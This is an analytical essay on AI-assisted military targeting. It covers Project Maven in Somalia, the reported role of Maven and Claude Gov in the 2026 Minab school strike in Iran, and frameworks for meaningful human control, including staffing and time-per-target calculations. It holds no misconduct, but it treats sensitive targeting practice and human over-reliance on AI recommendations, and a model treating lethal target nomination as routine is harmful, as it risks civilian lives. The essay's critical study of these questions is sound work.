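A single accuracy figure also leaves out much of what a commander needs to know. A model that misses half the trucks on a road and one that mistakes sheds for trucks might both score 50%, but the second is more likely to get someone in a shed killed. Even with perfect recognition, a commander would still have to decide whether to attack. If 100 vehicles use a road and one carries fighters, a perfect vehicle detector marks all 100, including 99 carrying people it would be unlawful to attack.

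### Somalia before and after Maven

For Somalia, Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007 and counts the minimum number of civilians each reportedly killed. Bot Mutiny, a news site, gives the figures in its summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

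| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher toll per strike, but with so few strikes, the shift from 1 in 7 to slightly more than 1 in 5 could easily be chance. A gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the true risk had stayed the same.

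The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, but other things changed besides Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes without AI. Because they came late in the period before Maven, the comparison is largely between strikes under strict rules without Maven and strikes under looser rules with it.

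To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions from a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". He is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but for the same reason there is no good evidence that it increased harm.

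It is still plausible that Maven contributed, because it was built to find more targets and speed up attacks. The programme also had reasons to take risks in Somalia. Its integration lead, Colin Carroll, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. But engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the very low accuracy in unfamiliar terrain may not apply there. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the response, as Bot Mutiny reports it, includes no figures for Somalia.

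*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military introduced the software at Baledogle, an airbase where US special forces were stationed. If the models ran on servers at the base, a supplier with a strict cloud-only rule might have made the military send its drone video to a distant data centre. That would have used some bandwidth and added a short delay. Officers would still have received the detections and approved strikes under the looser rules.

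## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

By 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Maven had grown from software for analysing drone video into a system that helped staff compile lists of targets. That morning, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US military records still listed the school as part of the base. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but has not published the results, so most of what outsiders know about AI's part in the strike comes from anonymous officials.

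### Maven and Claude in the campaign

US officials have given few details on the record. Admiral Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said they used "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on strikes (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026)). Neither statement includes the number of targets the software proposed.

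Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven recommended sites to attack on the first day. They also said it cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. That number alone is weak evidence of how much AI contributed, since many of the targets may have been on file for years. It also doesn't mean that officers had only 86 seconds to consider each target, because staff can prepare strikes on buildings weeks ahead.

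Claude's role is less clear than Maven's. The war began the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but Futurism reports that the military kept relying on Claude during the offensive. Lawfare notes that the timing led people to speculate that Claude Gov was partly to blame for the school strike. There appears to be no public evidence that Claude handled any file on the building. OpenAI had signed its own agreement only the day before the war began, so its models almost certainly played no part.

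### How the base became a school

The building that housed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school once belonged to the naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on satellite imagery and New York Times reporting, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. A sports field was added on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The IRGC Navy still used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets.

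This information was all public. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows the bright walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The school had also been online for years, with a website that The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* calls vivid.

American analysts also noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with information on foreign militaries, oversees both an older database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

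The building therefore kept its military label. Just Security says the agency passed that label to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Officers there reportedly used it to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images.

### From the target list to the missile

According to Bloomberg's sources, Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. Nobody has said publicly whether the software picked out the building from many others or passed on an entry that staff would have considered anyway.

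Validation should have followed, but specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that changed the team's role. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer working from an outdated label will find nothing wrong with it.

Approval is the least documented step. No official has named the person who approved the strike or described the information in front of them.

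US officials say air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 in the morning, local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later (Amnesty International (2026)). Between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no country in the war except the United States is known to operate. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have some, but no US official has offered evidence. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons that hit the area were highly accurate guided ones and that their guidance and engines had not failed.

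Sources disagree about how many missiles hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, while Just Security describes three strikes. Just Security reports that after the first explosion the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and that the second strike hit that room.

Assessment, the last step of the kill chain, seems to have worked quickly. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. But on 4 March Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that US forces "never target civilian targets" (Michigan Public (2026)). Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, the closest the military has come to accepting responsibility.

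### How many people died

The lowest of the main counts are also the most recent. In September, the UN mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, and at least 95 wounded. Airwars updated its page in October, so it may have drawn on the mission's work.

Iranian state media put the toll at 168. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, cited the same number as a reported figure in March (OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026)). Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) is an Iranian journalist's account of the bombing, with an introduction by the organisation Femena. The introduction gives 168 dead, 110 of them students, but the account's subtitle gives 167 students. The figure of 110 students and the mission's figure of 123 children can both be correct, since some of the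 children may not have been pupils.

Higher figures circulated early in the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN spoke of at least 175 dead, and Turse (2026) gives the same minimum in *Pentagon Report*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to Iranian state media, but 168 was probably the total number of dead rather than the number of children.

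### Human error, bad databases or too much trust in Maven

The strike was first attributed to human error. On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime" (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Washington Post (2026), which interviewed more than a dozen anonymous sources, also described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Sources told the news site Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame.

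But the officials were using "human error" broadly. According to Futurism, they said that bombing the school was ultimately human error regardless of how the military had selected the target. By that definition, nothing investigators learned about the software could have changed the officials' conclusion. The Arms Control Association writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment described an AI-generated target list and inadequate human supervision, but the Association still calls AI's role unclear.

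In June Bloomberg reported on the disconnected databases and the missed note. This explained why the military label had survived for so long, but not why nobody checked it before the strike. Three sources gave CNN one reason, saying that staff had for "expediency" ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence.

Bloomberg's September investigation again linked the strike to AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some Central Command staff reportedly trusted Maven's recommendations too much and expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company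 was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

If staff expected Maven to warn them, they made what Skitka calls an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong. This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which staff received warnings and ignored them. The accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in one program while staff relied on another, or if the alerts said only that a record was old and staff expected Maven to catch anything serious. If staff ignored alerts, they were in too much of a hurry for more alerts to help much, but if they never got a warning, they might have acted on one.

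David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, and he presented no new evidence. His view is compatible with Bloomberg's reporting, since a person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on a recommendation.

These explanations mostly concern different steps, so several can be true at once. The table lists what would probably have happened if the military had avoided just one of the reported failures.

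| Reported failure | Would avoiding it alone have spared the school? |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the main database | Probably, because the building would have lost its military label |
| Staff ignored alerts to recheck old intelligence | Probably, if they had looked at a recent image |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendation | Only if they had also looked beyond the database |
| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Possibly, if they had used images or public sources |

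Distrust of Maven alone would not have been enough to catch the error, because a sceptical officer who checked the official database would have found the same wrong label.

The sources also have reasons to favour one explanation over another. Officers may prefer to blame the software, while Palantir has a commercial interest in blaming the data. The inquiry's report could settle much of this, because investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth in October for a release date. Senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest,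 according to *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026). It does not appear to have been released by early December.

### Whether the strike was a war crime

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, and the mission is also severely critical of the Iranian government. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that in September the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February. One hit the school, which the mission called "clearly identifiable". The other killed 22 civilians in Lamerd, and Central Command denies responsibility for it. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies.

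In news reports of the mission's finding, Keaten quotes the crime of "launching indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The facts known so far do not fit either description easily. People had chosen the particular building that the missiles hit, so the attack was not indiscriminate in the ordinary sense, but they apparently believed the building was military.

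Just Security gives this mistaken belief more weight. It finds that the strike violated the principle of distinction on its face, because the school was a civilian object whatever anyone believed. Under the more lenient US view, a reasonable, good-faith belief satisfies the duty of distinction. The case for a violation is stronger on precautions. Failing to verify a target would be a violation in its own right, and Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the duty to verify with the use of years-old data on a fixed building whose new function was visible in unclassified images.

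A war crime generally requires more than a violation. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove intent and knowledge, and Just Security thinks the evidence falls well short. The United States is also not a party to the treaty. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic, which would require showing that a particular person had a duty to update or verify the data, knew or should have known about that duty, and neglected it.

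The later reporting strengthens the case for dereliction more than the case for a war crime. Just Security wrote that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the wrong classification. The 2019 note contained such a warning but apparently never reached them. The alerts CNN described did reach the staff, but they were about the age of the intelligence, and an officer who ignores such an alert may be negligent without knowing that the building is a school.

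If officers knew what the first missile had hit and still let others follow, they would have much less claim to an honest mistake. But if the crew fired all the missiles together on a fixed plan, nobody may have had the chance to reconsider. Just Security says the investigation has to establish which happened.

### Did a person approve the strike?

A person almost certainly approved the strike, since US doctrine requires it. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and no published account suggests that any software could have launched the missiles by itself.

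But this does not establish what the person approved. Reviewing 1,000 targets at one minute each would take one officer nearly 17 hours, so whoever approved the first day's list probably relied on others for most of the entries. They may not have seen the school as a separate entry. The intelligence agency had labelled the building as part of the naval base, so an officer could have approved an attack on the base with the building as one of several aimpoints. In that case, the approval process would not have included a specific decision about the school.

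### Could that person have known it was a school?

The approving officer could have learned that the building was a school, but probably not from the target file. The evidence was in commercial satellite images, on the school's website and in the analysts' separate system, so someone had to look for it.

Time was probably not the main obstacle. If checking a recent image takes ten minutes per target, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours (about 167 hours of work in total). Compressed timelines may explain why nobody checked in the final days, but the building had been a school for about a decade, so analysts could have checked it long before the war.

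Hindsight makes the check look easier than it would have been. An analyst who opens a thousand images does not know which one contains a school, and a military base can have a football pitch too. Only the fence, the public entrances and the painted walls together would have made the building's use fairly clear. If there is doubt about whether a school is in military use, the law requires attackers to presume that it isn't, but that presumption could protect the children in Minab only if someone first suspected that the building was a school.

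Responsibility therefore extends beyond the officer who gave final approval. That officer may have had no particular reason to doubt this entry, while the analysts who knew about the school had no say in the strike. Commanders could have gotten this information to the officer by requiring a recent image of every fixed target near a town.

### Would a cloud-only rule have made a difference?

A cloud-only rule would almost certainly not have saved the school. People had already chosen the building, and a Tomahawk, like the missile in the warehouse example, needs no language model on board. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warns that AI weapons cannot tell a combatant from a child. That is a serious objection to autonomous weapons, but it doesn't apply here because these missiles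 did not have to make that distinction.

A rule like OpenAI's would not have changed the rest of the process either. Claude Gov already ran in classified clouds, and Maven could recommend a site just as easily from a data centre. Monitoring by the supplier would probably not have helped, because anyone reviewing a request about this building would have read that it was an IRGC facility, which is a lawful target.

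Someone who believes cloud models play only a limited part in killing could reply that this mistake did not require AI. The wrong label was older than the war, and staff working by hand might have used it too. In 1999, without Maven, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. Lawfare similarly argues that the problem lies in how the Defense Department works rather than in the presence of AI in the kill chain.

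This reply is partly right, but it leaves out the effect of speed. Without Maven, staff might have put fewer targets on the first day's list and spent longer on each, and they might have left off a minor building at the edge of a base. Outsiders cannot test this without the target lists and the records of how staff used the software.

The software's access to databases would have mattered much more than whether it ran in the cloud. A model that could read only the official records would have repeated the military label wherever it ran. If it could also read the analysts' 2019 note, it could have shown staff that two American records disagreed about the building. Central Command has since had Maven changed to flag such inconsistencies, but the software still cannot correct the official databases itself.

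## Where meaningful human judgment sits

Somebody almost certainly approved the strike on the school in Minab, but may not have seen the school as a separate entry on the list. That possibility matters for the broad claim's fifth premise, that a person who decides to strike is exercising judgment. Officials who promise to keep a human in the loop tend to conflate four things that the premise requires us to distinguish.

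An officer is present if they could step in, for instance because they are on duty when the target list goes out. They approve a target by formally authorizing it. They decide if they could either strike or hold back and they choose one. They judge if they make that choice by weighing reasons and evidence about this particular target. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, an officer who settles a doubtful case by tossing a coin has made a decision and must answer for it, but hasn't exercised judgment.

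### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that having a person in the loop falls well short of control. That person may have too little information or too few options to affect the outcome, as when the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the people and machines together as one system.

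Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if you would not have held it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a method for finding out whether children are at a target, which has to report children when they are there and none when they aren't. They also describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by looking for snow in the background, as researchers later realized. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. In the same way, a staff that destroys a real missile store has not tracked the facts if it would also have destroyed a school labeled as a missile store.

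Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If the people who understand the system are not the ones who accept responsibility, nobody is in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The reported facts of Minab look similar, since some staff expected Maven to flag outdated data while Palantir said the data was not its responsibility.

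The account requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose, a gap its authors acknowledge. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict to carry out an unlawful attack, both conditions are met, because the weapon does what the commander wants. A well-controlled system can therefore be used to commit a crime, and control mainly makes it clear who is guilty. The account also does not specify how reliably a system must respond to those reasons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to make the framework easier to apply and begins by resolving an ambiguity in it.

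### Control without a single decision

The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof thinks most people in this debate look for control in the wrong place. Her ICRC post *Autonomous weapons* (2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 targeting practitioners, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm and a recommendation of which bombs to use. The pilot flies to the release area without seeing the compound. The computer suggests when to drop the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and satellite signals guide the bomb to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence on the target or does the legal analysis.

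No AI chose this target, and the pilot still exercised very little judgment. Other people had set the objective, developed and validated the target, and weighed the harm, so control was spread across the organization, and Ekelhof does not conclude that the strike was out of control. In a related article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, she writes that any consensus in the international debate rests on meaningful human control, but that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice".

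Ekelhof's description fits US doctrine well, but a chain of people can also hide the fact that nobody exercised judgment. If the analyst trusts the database, the lawyer trusts the analyst's label, and the commander trusts both, control is spread across three people who have not looked at the building. Ekelhof identifies where people could exercise judgment, but someone still has to establish that they did.

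Some critics would prevent this by requiring a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate. The group argues that pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not meaningful control. The F-16 pilot might fail that standard, even if colleagues had spent a month studying the compound. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They accept that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance, but doubt that existing procedures give commanders a good enough understanding of what new systems can and cannot do.

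### What the software does to the people

Both accounts assume that officers can exercise judgment as long as the procedure allows it. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI systems weaken that ability. Working with fast computers encourages quick, automatic reasoning in place of slow deliberation. The operator usually can't see how a model reached its answer, and the model leaves out whatever nobody has turned into data. Suppliers also update the software so often that operators may never learn where it fails. An officer who gets a doubtful order from a commander can consider that commander's training and prejudices, but doesn't have that kind of knowledge about a model.

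Her most distinctive worry is that people who quickly approve machine-generated options will, over time, lose the habit of treating killing as a grave moral choice, and with it the skill of making that choice well.

This is a prediction based on philosophy and laboratory psychology. Schwarz cites no measurements of targeting staff before and after years of using AI. The West Point cadets followed fewer wrong recommendations than civilians did, which gives some reason to think that training can slow the decline. Officers could also come to know a model better than a new commander if somebody kept a record of its mistakes. Schwarz does not want to abandon meaningful human control as a legal standard, because it can secure at least some human involvement.

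Wood and colleagues limit the concern to certain kinds of software. A tool that transcribes calls lets staff hand over analytical work, whereas one that nominates targets may let them hand over the decision about who might die. The distinction is useful, though they add that both tools can make the same mistake. A mistranslated call can put a family home on a target list even if no software nominates targets.

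Even if the software undermines judgment, the person at the end of the chain may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car built to buckle in a crash, because the human operator absorbs the moral and legal impact and protects the technology's reputation. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error because operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, and managers had tolerated a troublesome pipe for weeks.

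Elish grants that the operators' actions made the accident worse. Her concept explains why people blame the nearest person too much, but not how to determine how much blame that person deserves. It also fits military targeting imperfectly. After Minab, officials spoke of "human error" without naming anyone, so the phrase protected individuals as well as the software.

### Four conditions for a real approval

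Despite their disagreements, these writers suggest what an officer needs before an approval can count as judgment:

- **Time** to examine the particular target, at a pace that allows deliberation.
- **Evidence independent of the machine**, which could show that the machine is wrong.
- **Competence** to understand that evidence and to know how the software tends to fail.
- **Power to refuse**, so that a "no" takes the target off the list and does not harm the officer's career.

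Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, has a similar list of five requirements: access to the basis of the recommendation, a view of the uncertainty, practical time, authority to question or refuse, and a traceable record. Her list differs most on evidence, since an officer at Minab could have had full access to the basis of the recommendation and still have found only the old military label. The traceable record is valuable because it lets an investigator find out later whether anyone exercised judgment.

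The competence condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. In February 2026 the Army was preparing an eight-hour course for soldiers who would operate Maven, according to the U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding the software so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as possible. Targeting staff have other training, and eight hours may be plenty for learning the menus, but it is very little time to learn when Maven's recommendations go wrong.

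An officer's power to reject a target depends on more than rank. The officers in Gaza who described constant demands for more targets may have had the formal right to reject a name, but when a commander tracks approvals, each rejection counts against the officer who makes it.

### A bakery on the target list

A thought experiment shows what each condition contributes. Suppose an inspector secretly adds a working bakery to a list of 1,000 targets. The bakery's folder lists it as a communications post with a high score and looks much like the other folders. The inspector has arranged for colleagues to stop the strike before launch, so nobody is in danger. An officer reviews the list.

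| What the officer lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The officer sees people queuing for bread in a new image and removes the bakery |
| Time | The officer approves the entry without opening the image |
| Independent evidence | The officer checks carefully, but only against the record that the inspector altered |
| Competence | The officer opens the image and takes the oven's chimney for an antenna |
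| Power to refuse | The officer objects, a superior insists, and the officer signs |

In each of the last four cases, the bakery stays on the list and the log contains the same valid approval, as it would if the building really were a communications post. Nozick's test, applied to a headquarters, is that an approval reflects judgment about the facts only if the officer would have withheld it had the facts been different.

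Catching the bakery is not enough, because an officer who rejects everything would catch it too. The inspector should also add a real communications post with an untidy folder and see whether the officer keeps it. Using three bakeries instead of one makes a lucky pass less likely. Someone who crosses out one entry in ten at random has a 10% chance of removing a single bakery, but only a 0.1% chance of removing all three.

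The experiment tests only one part of judgment, whether officers get the facts right. To test how they weigh lives, the inspector would have to add a target such as a real but minor command post beneath a block of flats, with an accurate estimate of 40 civilian deaths. Staff who only confirm that the post exists would approve the strike.

Minab was in effect an accidental version of this test. An old database supplied the false entry, as the inspector would, but nobody was waiting to stop the missiles. The staff did not catch the entry for the school, though a single case cannot show how many other false entries they caught that week.

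### How long twenty officers have

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Al-Monitor's *No aborts. Good luck* (2026) that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 20 officers reviewed 1,000 targets and worked 24 hours without a pause, they would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes between them, or 28.8 minutes per target. If each target needed three checks, such as its identity, the civilians nearby and the legal restrictions, each check would get 9.6 minutes. If each officer worked one eight-hour shift instead, they would have 9.6 minutes per target and 3.2 per check.

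Half an hour might be enough to look at a recent image and read a short folder, but not to find out what goes on inside an unfamiliar building. Buzatu similarly calculates that reviewing 500 recommendations in a day, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours, or 16 to 32 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting lawyers and commanders. She notes that no public report describes a review staff of that size for Iran, but that this doesn't prove there was none.

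The pace could rise much further. GZERO Media (2026) reports an estimate by Katrina Manson, author of a book on Maven, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Manson thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding as a result. Army leaders have an even more ambitious goal, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). They want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

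For each pace, the table assumes 20 officers working without a pause. The figure for the weeks after the first day comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), which counts more than 11,000 targets in 29 days.

| Pace | Minutes per target | Minutes per check, with three checks |
|---|---|---|
| About 360 a day (Iran after the first day) | 80 | 27 |
| 1,000 a day (Iran on the first day) | 28.8 | 9.6 |
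| 5,000 a day (Manson's figure for Maven) | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 an hour (the Army's goal) | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Real headquarters may have many more than 20 officers approving targets, and not every target that software processes reaches one of them. But the number of officers has to grow in proportion to the number of targets for each target to get the same attention. Going from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 would require 100 officers instead of 20.

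The first day's tempo cannot show by itself that nobody exercised judgment, because most of the work on that day's targets was done earlier. In the U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Caine describes "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning and refinement" of the target set. If the same 20 officers had worked on 1,000 folders for two years of 250 eight-hour days, they would have had 80 officer-hours for each folder.

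But early preparation only helps if somebody keeps it up to date, as the old military label on the Minab school shows. If a building has changed hands since its folder was prepared, ten minutes with a new image are more useful than eighty hours of earlier work.

Staff also did not prepare every target in advance. By 8 April US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, including more than 4,000 dynamic ones that emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY's *US-Iran War*. That is about 100 dynamic targets a day over 40 days, so 20 officers working around the clock could in theory have spent almost five hours on each. In practice, the time available depends on the target. If a truck will reach a town in twelve minutes, a larger staff can divide up the checks but still has only twelve minutes to finish them.

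The fifth premise is therefore false as a general rule. It would have to hold for every strike a person approves, and the Israeli officer's account of 20-second checks in Gaza, if accurate, is a counterexample. The premise may well be true of a fixed target that analysts vetted from separate sources and looked at again on the morning of the strike. Outsiders can't tell how often it was true on the first day in Iran, because nobody has published how many reviewers there were or what they looked at.

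### Judgments made before the approval

Even an officer who meets all four conditions is applying choices that other people have already made. One is who may be a target. If the people who train a model count interior ministry employees as militants, an officer who later confirms that a man works for the ministry has not confirmed that he is a militant. Another is how many civilian deaths commanders will accept for a given kind of target. If the limit is five and an officer finds that a strike would kill four neighbours, the officer will probably approve it, but whoever set the limit, perhaps months before, made the harder moral choice.

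Keeping the databases current takes judgment as well as clerical work. An agency with too few analysts has to choose which records to recheck, leaving any mistakes in the rest for another year.

The threshold score for a nomination has the widest effect of all. An order to lower it can add thousands of names at once, whereas an approving officer removes them one at a time. A language model may not have a threshold. If an analyst asks it for "likely" missile stores, the number of buildings it returns depends on how it applies the word "likely". A new version of the model may apply the word more loosely without anyone having decided that it should.

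That case is a problem for Tim McFarland's argument in ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) that because people write the software that controls a weapon, humans ultimately defined the process it follows. The argument works well for a rule such as "ignore anything slower than a missile", which somebody wrote and could defend, but less well for a trained model. People chose the examples and the goal for the model that sorted wolves from huskies, but nobody chose for it to rely on the snow.

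Early choices have advantages over a hurried approval at the end. Commanders can make them in peacetime, with advice from lawyers and regional experts, and can test the results. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants. It argues that public debate about the strike should examine the developers and the campaign planner who allowed the weapon into that area, as well as the operator.

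However, a general rule cannot settle a particular case. A limit of five deaths doesn't help if nobody knows that a family moved into the building yesterday. Somebody still has to check whether striking that building would comply with the rule, and if the approving officer doesn't, perhaps nobody will.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

AI could improve this by taking over the dull work and leaving people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software existed, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and "like 3 percent" analysing it (CSIS). An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Software that searches them could also find a school in images that no analyst would have reached.

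The staffing figures from Maven exercises show how many fewer people targeting might need. The comparison of about 20 people with the 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000 comes from Probasco, who interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and contractors in 2023 and early 2024 and watched one exercise. She does not define the performance that the smaller team matched or compare how often the two teams chose a wrong target, and details of the system were unsuitable for publication. An exercise is also an easier test than a war, because soldiers fire at practice targets that civilians will not have moved into overnight.

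Cukor's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much human analysis was lost. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did the work of 60 full-time analysts. If Maven took over all the data gathering, its 20 users would do the work of 20, so the smaller team would produce the same output with a third of the human analysis. The exact fraction means little, because Cukor was giving an impression and many of the 2,000 were surely not analysts. But cutting a staff by 99% can reduce the total time for judgment even when software does all the data gathering.

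A commander who kept 60 people would have as much analysis as before and far better data. One who kept 200 could give every target more than three times the attention it got in 2003 and assign some staff to look only for reasons not to strike. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, argues that such tools can save staff while maintaining human judgment. One of its case studies is the resupply of ammunition to artillery units, where an officer freed from spreadsheets could move to checking targets.

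Whether faster data gathering leads to more thought about each target depends on how commanders use the hours it saves. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets US forces can strike in a day. If a staff gathers its data ten times faster but takes on ten times as many targets, each target gets no more thought than before.

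## Limits on what the model does instead of where it runs

A rule about what a model does, unlike a rule that keeps it in a data centre, could affect how much thought people give each target, because it limits the tasks the software performs or sets conditions on how people use the results. For example, a force might forbid the use of software to propose people for attack, whether the software runs in Virginia, in a container of servers near the front or on an officer's laptop.

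A rule about where a model runs is easier to check than a rule about what it does. An inspector who knows which computers hold the model's weights can tell whether a drone carries it. But an analyst can in effect ask a model to nominate people without using the word "target", for example by asking it to summarize the reports on forty men, "most suspicious first". To check what the model does, inspectors therefore need to see how staff use its answers.

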